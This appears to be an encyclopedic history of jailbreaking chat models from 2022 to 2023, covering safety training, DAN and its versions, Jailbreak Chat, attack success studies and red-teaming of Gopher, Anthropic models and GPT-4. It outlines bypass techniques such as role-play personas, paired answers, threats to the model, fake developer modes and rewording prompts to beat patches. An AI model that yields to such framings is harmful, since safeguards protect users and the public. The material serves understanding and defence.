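# Jailbreak attacks on ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and their successors: from hand-written prompts to systematic attack design

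## What a jailbreak is and which safeguards it bypasses

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to produce output that its developer's safeguards are meant to prevent. The input may be one sentence or a conversation of many turns, and the user may want anything from a rude joke to instructions for a weapon. Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude all have such safeguards, and people have tried to bypass them since ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022.

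The term "jailbreak" predates language models. Unix-like operating systems can confine a program to one part of the file system, called a "jail", and the term may come from tools for breaking out of it. Owners of iPhones and games consoles later used it for removing the manufacturer's limits on the device's software. Unlike a phone jailbreak, which alters the phone, a jailbreak prompt leaves the model unchanged, so its refusals remain intact for the next user.

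### How a chat model learns to answer and to refuse

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The developer runs an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to make it better at predicting the next token. A token is a word or fragment of a word, represented in software as an integer. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including text that no company would want from a customer assistant, because the training data contained plenty of it.

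Predicting web text is a different task from helping a user. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the pretraining objective "misaligned" for this reason and described how OpenAI addressed the problem in GPT-3, its large model of 2020. The researchers first used instruction tuning, in which about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts and GPT-3 was trained on about 13,000 prompts to imitate those answers.

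Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) followed. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

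where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The researchers then had the chat model generate answers $y$ and adjusted it to maximise, in the simplest version of their method,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the imitation-trained model assigned to it. The second term penalises drift from that earlier model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

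InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3, including harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritized helpfulness during training and left refusals to later work. They wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what the user asked, even when this could cause real harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

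Training models to refuse harmful requests required its own data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers brought ordinary tasks to the model and picked the better of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of the two. A reward model trained on both sets could then reward help with ordinary requests and polite refusal of harmful ones. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers.

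The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. In the same experiments, a reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. Larger models handled the mixture of data better. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness from one to ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained for one goal or for both and again finds a conflict in the joint training. But harmlessness training also improved scores on adversarial tests that penalise answers which only look helpful, so the conflict isn't a simple trade-off.

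Refusing was probably easier for the models to learn than being helpful. Bai and colleagues noted that a stock reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, since the model only has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Because the crowdworkers in their study always chose the worse answer, the data also never taught the models what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request would look like beyond the first turn of a dialogue. *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022, changed the source of the harmlessness data by starting with a purely helpful model and using feedback from an AI system to make it harmless.

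ChatGPT was trained with similar methods. According to OpenAI (2022), trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, then ran several rounds of ranking and reinforcement learning. This time, it also tried to make the model refuse some requests. Whether the model refuses depends on how it classifies a request from its wording and context. A jailbreak changes the wording or context while still getting the user what they wanted. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation for why this works so often.

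### What reaches the model, and how a reply comes out

A chat model receives more than the user's latest message. The company that runs the product usually begins the input with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about the assistant's role, tone and limits and which the user doesn't normally see. The earlier turns of the conversation, any documents or web pages the product has fetched, and the newest message come after it. All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. A window long enough to hold a whole book also gives an attacker room to include hundreds of invented examples or to build up an attack gradually over many turns.

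In *Prompt injection*, a collection of his blog posts, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the difference between instructions and user input is "flattened down" to one sequence of integers. He showed this in May 2023 by defeating a defence that an OpenAI-backed course had recommended, which was to put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to summarise whatever stood between them. Willison supplied a text about owls, added a made-up summary so that the task looked finished, and then asked for a poem about a panda, which the model wrote. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than other text, but this priority is a learned tendency that nothing in the model's architecture enforces.

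The model's reply is partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it listed among the model's limitations a sensitivity to small changes in phrasing and to "attempting the same prompt multiple times". OpenAI's example concerned factual questions, but refusals are sampled too, so a request the model has refused several times may succeed when it is sent again.

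### The layers around the model

The innermost safeguard is the model's own refusal to answer harmful requests. A developer can add safety classifiers, which are separate models that check the user's input before the chat model answers or check the output before the user sees it. They block whatever they classify as harmful. The developer can also monitor accounts over time and suspend those that repeatedly probe the safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately avoids the classifiers and account monitoring, and has only the model's refusals to bypass.

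ChatGPT had two of these layers in 2022. OpenAI's launch announcement says the company had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests and was using an external filter, the Moderation API, to "warn or block certain types of unsafe content". OpenAI expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content, and asked users to report these mistakes. The announcement doesn't mention account monitoring or bans. Over the following years, developers added stronger layers, including classifiers designed to guard against particular dangers, and paid outsiders to attack those classifiers. In October 2025, when OpenAI released a web browser with ChatGPT built in, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described overlapping guardrails and a rapid-response system for detecting attack campaigns. Willison welcomed the monitoring because a company that sees all its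 users' traffic can catch a new attack early, but he doubted that overlapping guardrails would stop attackers with time and money.

Suppose a bookseller runs a chat assistant that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks it to write a letter from the detective to her sister, dated a week after the final chapter. The input classifier screens for questions about endings and lets the request through. The model would have refused to name the murderer if asked outright, but it treats the request as creative writing and names him in the second paragraph. The output classifier then compares the letter with a list of endings and blocks it. The prompt got past two layers and failed at the third, so without the output classifier it would have been a successful jailbreak. Account monitoring covers many requests, so it would not flag a single letter, but forty letters about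 forty novels in an evening might get the reader's account closed.

The claim that someone "jailbroke" a model is not very informative unless it specifies which safeguards were active, because breaking the model alone is a different achievement from breaking the finished product with every layer of safeguards switched on.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a related attack. Willison (2024), who popularised the term "prompt injection", objected to this and proposed separate definitions, which the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model. He uses "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that join their developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text from someone else.

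His standard example is an email assistant. The owner asks it to go through the inbox, where a stranger has sent a message telling the assistant to find password-reset emails, forward them and delete the evidence. Forwarding an email is part of the assistant's job and need not be forbidden in itself, but here the harm comes from doing it on the stranger's instructions. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a typical jailbreak the user is the attacker trying to get past the developer's rules.

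Sources disagree on how jailbreaking differs from prompt injection. According to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, an article by the security vendor Pillar Security, two widely used catalogues of attacks on AI systems, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection because both kinds of attack manipulate a model through crafted input. *Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024), a researcher's blog post, treats injection as a technique and jailbreaking as one of its possible goals. A writer at Learn Prompting, a site that teaches prompt writing, says he gave up his earlier understanding of the terms after a public exchange that included Willison.

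Some attacks are both prompt injections and jailbreaks. In 2023 someone used disguised text on a web page to hijack Microsoft's Bing assistant, which could read the page from the browser's sidebar. The text made the assistant return to a persona Microsoft had tried to suppress and drop its limits on what it would answer. Willison's distinction is still the more useful one for a history of jailbreaks, because it treats whether a model can maintain its refusals as a separate question from whether an application can distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's.

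### Terms for attacks and their results

NIST (2025), the US standards agency's terminology report, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows and can do. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the probability of a given output. If the bookseller's model were free to download, a reader could calculate which extra words make the murderer's name most probable. With black-box access, the reader can only send messages and see the replies, like anyone using ChatGPT or Claude through a browser. A transfer attack combines the two. The reader finds the extra words on the downloadable model, then pastes them into a closed one and gets the murderer's name there too.

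An ad hoc jailbreak is a prompt that somebody thought up and tried by hand. In a systematic attack, a program writes a prompt for any request the model is meant to refuse, checks the reply and rewrites the prompt until it works. A universal jailbreak is a single wording that works for all, or nearly all, such requests. Developers and testers differ on how close to all it must come.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack works. If an attack gets answers to 30 of 100 harmful requests, the rate is 30%. The rate depends on the grader, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a partial answer counts as a success, and just as much on how hard the attacker tries. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve co-authors, whose paper Willison reviews, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection,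 most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They used attacks that keep adjusting to the defence. Against one defence, Circuit Breaker, fixed prompts had an 8% success rate and the automated adaptive attack had a 100% success rate.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose so that its makers can fix what fails. The bookseller might pay staff to spend a week trying to extract endings before the assistant opens to customers. Anthropic's crowdworkers were red-teaming when they asked for help with a bank robbery, and their conversations became training data. AI developers now report much of this work in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Red-teamers can try only a small part of the possible inputs, and customers keep trying more after release. OpenAI counted on this in 2022 when it released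 ChatGPT as a free research preview and offered up to $500 in API credits in a feedback contest. It wrote that it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could arise in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", and in feedback that would help it find new risks.

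## The first ChatGPT jailbreaks, December 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of the day users had found several ways around its refusals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected screenshots of them in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. Users asked for things like instructions for hotwiring a car or making methamphetamine, largely for the fun of getting an answer. Their prompts put the forbidden request in a different setting, and the better-known jailbreaks of 2023 mostly recombined the same few techniques.

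### Bypasses from the first week

In the simplest jailbreaks, users told ChatGPT that it was acting, for instance as an evil character in a play, and asked for the character's lines. Others asked for a story that included the forbidden instructions. These approaches didn't always work. One user asked for information "to ensure the accuracy of my novel" and failed, perhaps because this only added an excuse to a direct question. But a hacker known as Amadon later got information about making explosives by telling ChatGPT that they were playing a game in a fantasy world without content guidelines, according to GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack*.

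Other users claimed an authority they didn't have, and ChatGPT couldn't check their claims. In the "filter improvement mode" prompt, the user told ChatGPT that it was helping to improve its filters and should answer forbidden questions plainly instead of refusing as usual. Another user claimed to be testing how language models handle controversial topics.

Some users asked ChatGPT for examples of how an AI should not respond, which made a harmful answer the correct one. On 4 December Willison described a variant set in an "opposites world", where the user asks what a truly good character might do. He noted that earlier turns in the conversation strongly affected ChatGPT's replies, so a user who persisted might eventually get it to comply. His own attempt ended with ChatGPT suggesting cannibalism. He had already seen people call the process "jailbreaking".

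Users also asked for the answer in an unusual format, such as a poem, computer code or the cute misspellings of "uwu" speech. One user, posting as Derek Parfait, had the model write jailbreaks. He asked for negative examples that could help make language models safe, and the model listed templates for getting past safeguards, such as an evil character in a play and a filter improvement mode. Researchers turned the idea of having a model write jailbreaks into a systematic attack about a year later.

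Mowshowitz concluded from these examples that if a model has a capability, people will find a way to use it, and that no amount of tuning the model's outputs will remove it. A collection of screenshots is weak evidence for such a strong claim, since people post their successes and seldom count their failures. He also saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards and that ChatGPT was answering fewer questions than at launch.

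### DAN

The best-known jailbreak of the period, DAN ("do anything now"), appeared on Reddit in mid-December under the title "DAN is my new friend". A 22-year-old college student with the username walkerspider, who gave reporters only the name Walker, wrote the prompt. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), he took the idea from a forum where users were making ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a teenage "mean girl". He told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that the prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing.

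The user walkerspider, whom Kotaku credits, almost certainly created the first DAN, though some accounts credit someone else. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN* attributes the first guide to u/Seabout, who posted on 15 December. But that post is titled "The Human version of DAN", which only makes sense if a DAN already existed. In walkerspider's first exchange with DAN, which Slashdot reproduces, the chatbot gives the date as 14 December 2022. That date is weak evidence on its own, especially since the prompt told the chatbot to make things up, but the title of u/Seabout's post and walkerspider's own interviews support the same conclusion.

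The first part of the original prompt introduced a second persona, DAN, an AI free of OpenAI's rules that could also pretend to browse the internet and present unverified information. The user could then ask ChatGPT to write what DAN would say instead of asking it to break a rule.

The second part told ChatGPT to answer every question twice, once under the label "GPT" and once under the label "DAN". ChatGPT could then refuse under the first label and go on to answer under the second. In one exchange that Know Your Meme reproduces, ChatGPT apologises and cites ethical guidelines as GPT, then claims as DAN that the moon landing was staged. The paired answers also let users see at once whether the persona was still working.

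The third part set up a reminder. Walker told the model that the user would type "Stay in character!" whenever it stopped playing DAN and answered as ordinary ChatGPT, and that it should then correct itself. This short reminder was enough to refer to the whole set-up because the earlier turns were still in the context window.

DAN 5.0, which a user called SessionGloomy posted on 4 February 2023, added the points threat. The prompt told ChatGPT that it had 35 tokens (points in a game, not tokens of text), would lose four each time it refused, and would cease to exist at zero. The technology investor Justine Moore used the threat with a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save a city was to switch off ChatGPT's content policies. ChatGPT declined to choose until Moore told it to stay in character and said it was down to 31 tokens. It then chose to save the city.

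Users could not carry out the threat. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that the model was only producing likely next words, and a plausible reply to a death threat is a frightened, compliant one. SessionGloomy thought the tokens were "scaring" DAN into submission, but the evidence was users' posts, none of which compared the prompt with and without its threat. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt traced jailbreaks of this kind to weaknesses in safety training in *Jailbroken* (2023).

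### Patches and new versions

Within days of Walker's post, some users found that DAN no longer worked. ChatGPT refused certain questions even as DAN, including questions about covid-19, and the reminder didn't help. Users changed the wording until the prompt worked again and posted the result under a new version number.

| Version | Date | Author | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Mid-December 2022 | walkerspider | Persona, paired answers, reminder |
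| DAN 2.0 | 16 December 2022 | AfSchool | Repairs to the original prompt |
| DAN 2.5 | After 2.0 | sinwarrior | Response to trigger words such as "inappropriate", which made ChatGPT drop the persona |
| DAN 3.0 | 9 January 2023 | David Blunk | New wording as refusals increased |
| DAN 5.0 | 4 February 2023 | SessionGloomy | Points threat |
| DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN") | 7 February 2023 | Other Reddit users | A further revision and a simplified version |

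The users believed that OpenAI was reading their forum and closing each loophole as it became popular. By early February they suspected that the company had trained ChatGPT to reject the name "DAN" itself, and they discussed using other names. OpenAI never confirmed this, and declined to comment on DAN to the Post and to Vice's Motherboard section. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model weekly in response to feedback, so a quick patch was possible.

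But a failed attempt was weak evidence of a patch, because ChatGPT's refusals vary from one attempt to the next. Journalists who tested DAN in February got mixed results. CNBC got it to write a violent haiku, but the prompt seemed to work only sporadically, according to Dirks (2023), in *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT*. At Motherboard, ChatGPT agreed to play DAN and then refused, as DAN, to say the worst word it knew or reveal a government secret. Researchers later got better evidence of what OpenAI had changed by running the same prompts on dated versions of the model.

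### Who wrote jailbreaks, and how OpenAI responded

DAN's makers were mostly hobbyists. Walker said he wanted a neutral persona, unlike the "evil" ones he saw on Reddit, and thought the restrictions also blocked harmless material. Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, enjoyed breaking things. SessionGloomy wanted to see whether the filters would fail and how popular the post would get. DAN's makers generally told Getahun that filters should exist but that OpenAI's had become too strict.

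Some users jailbroke ChatGPT for political reasons. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Motherboard that he disliked ChatGPT's "sociopolitical biases" and wanted to expose them, and some right-wing commentators called the chatbot "woke". The newsletter Garbage Day also reported that some users hoped a jailbreak would uncover an objective truth behind the filter. But DAN was instructed to invent answers when it had none, and it once said the earth was flat. Its makers had to look for a prompt that removed the refusals without producing nonsense.

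Early in 2023, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, created Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks in one place. Visitors could submit their own, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described his methods and motives. Albert compared a successful prompt to unlocking the next level of a game. One prompt on his site had ChatGPT play an evil confidant, who explained how to pick a lock. Albert also used jailbreaks for imitations of Hemingway, which ChatGPT would also write without them, because he found the jailbroken prose more concise.

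A user sent Albert a prompt called TranslatorBot, which presented the request as a translation job and could get GPT-4, OpenAI's newer model, to give detailed instructions for a Molotov cocktail. The evil confidant prompt worked only occasionally on GPT-4. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech who had used a jailbreak to get a basketball prediction out of ChatGPT, expected developers to keep disabling old prompts and users to keep finding new ones.

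An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them. Users who continually sent prompts that broke its policies could get a warning, a suspension or a ban. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme or a network of red-teamers. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he added. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that OpenAI was treating the chatbot as "a data operation" and that users were helping to build its guardrails by attacking them. With this approach, harmful answers reached users before OpenAI could learn from them.

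### Sorting the prompts

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied 78 jailbreaks from Albert's site, the latest dated 27 April 2023. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns listed by Learn Prompting, then compared their results and revised the categories until they agreed. They ended with ten patterns in three types, and a prompt could belong to more than one type.

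"Pretending", used in 97% of the prompts, changes the context of the conversation but keeps the question, as when ChatGPT plays a scientist explaining a diabolical plan. "Privilege escalation", used in about 18%, tries to lift the restrictions altogether, for example by asking ChatGPT to simulate a developer mode. "Attention shifting", used in about 6%, changes both the context and the task. One such prompt put the forbidden question inside a short Python program and asked ChatGPT to guess the program's output. The researchers thought pretending was so common because it took the least knowledge, whereas a translation trick required knowing two languages and a developer-mode trick required some familiarity with computing.

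They then tested 40 questions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They ran every question with every jailbreak five times on each model, for a total of 31,200 queries costing $402.21, and judged the replies by hand. Prompts that simulated a jailbreak succeeded 93.5% of the time. Prompts that hid the question in a program succeeded 69% of the time, and often failed because ChatGPT explained the program and ignored the question. Judging by the number of attempts, each of these patterns had only two prompts, so the ranking may reflect the particular prompts more than the patterns.

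The paper's text gives GPT-4 an average jailbreak success rate of 87.2%, but the counts in its tables give that rate for GPT-3.5 and 74.6% for GPT-4. Two of the eight categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, raise both rates because neither model refused anything in them, with or without a jailbreak. Without these categories, the rates are about 83% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for GPT-4. GPT-4 resisted the jailbreak prompts better than GPT-3.5, most clearly on harmful content such as cyberbullying.

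Liu and colleagues also compared versions of DAN. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0, from 6 March, in all 200. Fifty of each version's successes came from the categories without restrictions, so DAN 5.0 succeeded in only 43 of 150 attempts in the restricted categories. The researchers attributed DAN 5.0's poor result to OpenAI's patches. This is plausible, but they tested every version in the same period, so the later prompts may have been better written from the start.

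### Jailbreaks in the wild

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered prompts from a much wider range of sources, 14 in total, including Reddit, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels users had given them, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". The first version, from August 2023, covered 666 jailbreaks. The final version has 1,405, out of 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. Its earliest DAN prompt dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after Walker's.

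The researchers grouped similar prompts by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into another, linking those that were close enough, and using an algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 clusters. Most were small, came from about two accounts and circulated for an average of 42 days. Only 11 had nine or more prompts, and these lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven sources. The original DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread cluster, which stopped spreading after October 2023. Another cluster combined an order to ignore earlier instructions, a fictitious developer mode, and a claim that ChatGPT hadn't heard of this mode because its training data ended in 2021. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN cluster, but prompt length had no statistically significant relation to success.

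Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

GPT-4 wrote 30 test questions on each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and the researchers reviewed them. They combined each question with five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters and asked each combination five times, for 107,250 queries per model. ChatGLM, an open model that was also one of the targets, judged whether each reply answered the question. Its accuracy was 89.8% on 400 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, so small differences between the rates mean little.

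| Prohibited use | GPT-3.5: no jailbreak | GPT-3.5: average jailbreak | GPT-3.5: best jailbreak | GPT-4: no jailbreak | GPT-4: average jailbreak | GPT-4: best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% | 1.3% | 54.4% | 100% |
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% | 9.3% | 62.3% | 99.2% |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% | 100% | 12.0% | 46.9% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 91.0% | 100% |
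| All 13 uses | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |

The averages over all 13 uses combine very different cases. Both models answered almost every question about political lobbying without a jailbreak, and adding one made them answer slightly less often, because some personas declined tasks that didn't fit their character. The models refused nearly every plain question about illegal activity or fraud, but a typical jailbreak from Reddit or Discord got an answer more than half the time. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days.

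Unlike Liu and colleagues, Shen and colleagues found GPT-4 no safer overall. The two studies used different prompts, questions and graders, so we can't tell from them how much safer GPT-4 was. But an attacker needs only one good prompt, and the best ones worked on both models almost every time.

Shen and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with three external filters as safeguards. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the best prompt's success rate from 99.4% to 56.3%, but lowered the average across all the prompts by only about nine percentage points. The other two filters, from Together and Nvidia, made a difference of about three points or less.

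The clearest evidence on patching comes from three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The major jailbreak prompts succeeded on average 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Questions asked without a jailbreak succeeded about 41% of the time on all three. OpenAI's updates between March and June therefore hardly affected these prompts, but a later change affected jailbreaks in particular. The November model refused even to add one and one when the question was placed inside one of the blocked prompts. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against known jailbreak prompts, regardless of the question inside them.

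Such a safeguard is vulnerable to rewording. When the researchers introduced typing errors into 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate on the November model rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Translating the prompt into Chinese and back raised the rate to 60%, and having an older version of GPT-3.5 paraphrase it raised the rate to as much as 71.4%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original success rate. Three less popular jailbreaks, two from Discord and one from a website, worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

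## Testing GPT-4 before release, and what users found afterwards, 2022 to 2023

AI developers borrowed red-teaming from the military. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to US exercises of the 1960s, in which a "red team" stood for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for the United States. Computer security later adopted the practice, and companies soon had reason to try it on chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, after users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

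### A model that writes the tests

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted to catch such oversights before release. Hiring people to write test questions is expensive, and they can't think of everything, so the DeepMind team used a language model instead. One copy of Gopher, a pretrained model with 280 billion parameters, wrote questions for a second copy, which was given a hand-written prompt to make it behave like a chatbot. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations that people had labelled, judged whether each reply was offensive.

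The researchers first gave the question writer only the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. They sampled half a million different questions this way, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They then used these failures to train the question writer, and in one version rewarded it according to how offensive the grader rated each reply. That version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but its questions varied little, and 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

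The machine-written questions also revealed problems that human testers had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in an existing set of conversations in which people were paid to attack chatbots. Some failures suggested a direct fix. For example, the chatbot repeated a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in its training data, and the developers could delete it from there.

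Gopher had no safety training to defeat, so this experiment measured how often ordinary-looking questions led to bad answers more than how well a model resists a jailbreak. The results also depended on the classifier that graded the answers. Perez and colleagues pointed out that a classifier for hate speech won't detect misinformation, so even half a million tests can miss a kind of failure nobody expected.

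### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the larger exercise in which crowdworkers asked Anthropic's models for help with a bank robbery. The company paid 324 people in the United States to make an AI assistant "behave badly". After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, without knowing which model they were talking to.

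| Type of model | Safeguard | Result by harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, apart from one example conversation to set the format | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | The software generated 16 replies and showed the two that a reward model scored as least harmful | Hardest to attack overall |
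| RLHF | Reinforcement learning against the same reward model | Harder to attack as size increased, and level with rejection sampling at 52 billion parameters |

The main result, that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, calls for some caution. The scores came from the reward model that RLHF had trained those models to satisfy, which partly accounts for their good results. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. Rejection sampling did well on both measures, but Ganguli and colleagues thought this was largely because it gave evasive answers.

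The ratings also had problems. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, agreement among all four raters was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Some workers had asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a correct answer from a useless one.

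About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic recruited most of the workers on Mechanical Turk and paid them for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group, and changed the letter and the group each time. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python.

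The most significant gap in the crowdworkers' attacks was role-play. Anthropic's researchers, informally testing the RLHF model, found that it would produce offensive text if they asked it to enter "4chan mode", after the internet forum. They described this "roleplay attack" before ChatGPT's release and reported that the crowdworkers' nearly 39,000 attacks included none. Users found the same technique on the day ChatGPT was released, and nearly all the jailbreaks that Liu and colleagues studied used some form of it.

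### The experts who tested GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the company began recruiting outside experts that month to test it. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and many had advanced degrees, which the company acknowledged would influence the risks they looked for. In each round, OpenAI chose the areas that seemed most dangerous, had the experts probe them, added safeguards and tested again.

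The experts tested an early version with few safeguards, and later some precursors of the version OpenAI released. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. It never had access to the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI's own staff tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

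The experts who tested GPT-4 on weapons compared it with ordinary search engines and found that it could shorten some research by several hours without loss of accuracy. But its answers, especially the long ones, were often too vague or too inaccurate to use. The experts were able to judge the answers, but Anthropic hadn't been able to confirm that its crowdworkers could do the same.

OpenAI used the experts' prompts as training data, along with prompts from consenting users and prompts written by models. For some of the training, a copy of GPT-4 following written rules provided a second source of reward. This grader sorted each reply into a category, such as a refusal in the preferred style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. GPT-4 earned reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. To stop it from refusing everything on a sensitive topic, OpenAI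 had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, and checked that GPT-4 answered those. OpenAI also paid people to try to get around the refusals and trained on their rankings of the replies.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. It also followed company policy 29% more often when handling sensitive requests, such as medical questions. OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2023), credited six months of work using lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT, so the people who had jailbroken ChatGPT over the winter had helped to train GPT-4.

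OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that training on attempted bypasses "does not fully solve the problem", and printed two jailbreaks that worked on the launch version. One put GPT-4 into an "opposite mode" and asked for paired answers, as the DAN prompt had done three months earlier. The other, which OpenAI called one of the most effective methods then known, used the system prompt to give the model a hateful persona for supposedly academic purposes. In one of the card's before-and-after comparisons, the launch version still wrote a hostile sentence when asked for an antisemitic message that Twitter wouldn't remove.

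### What users found in the following weeks

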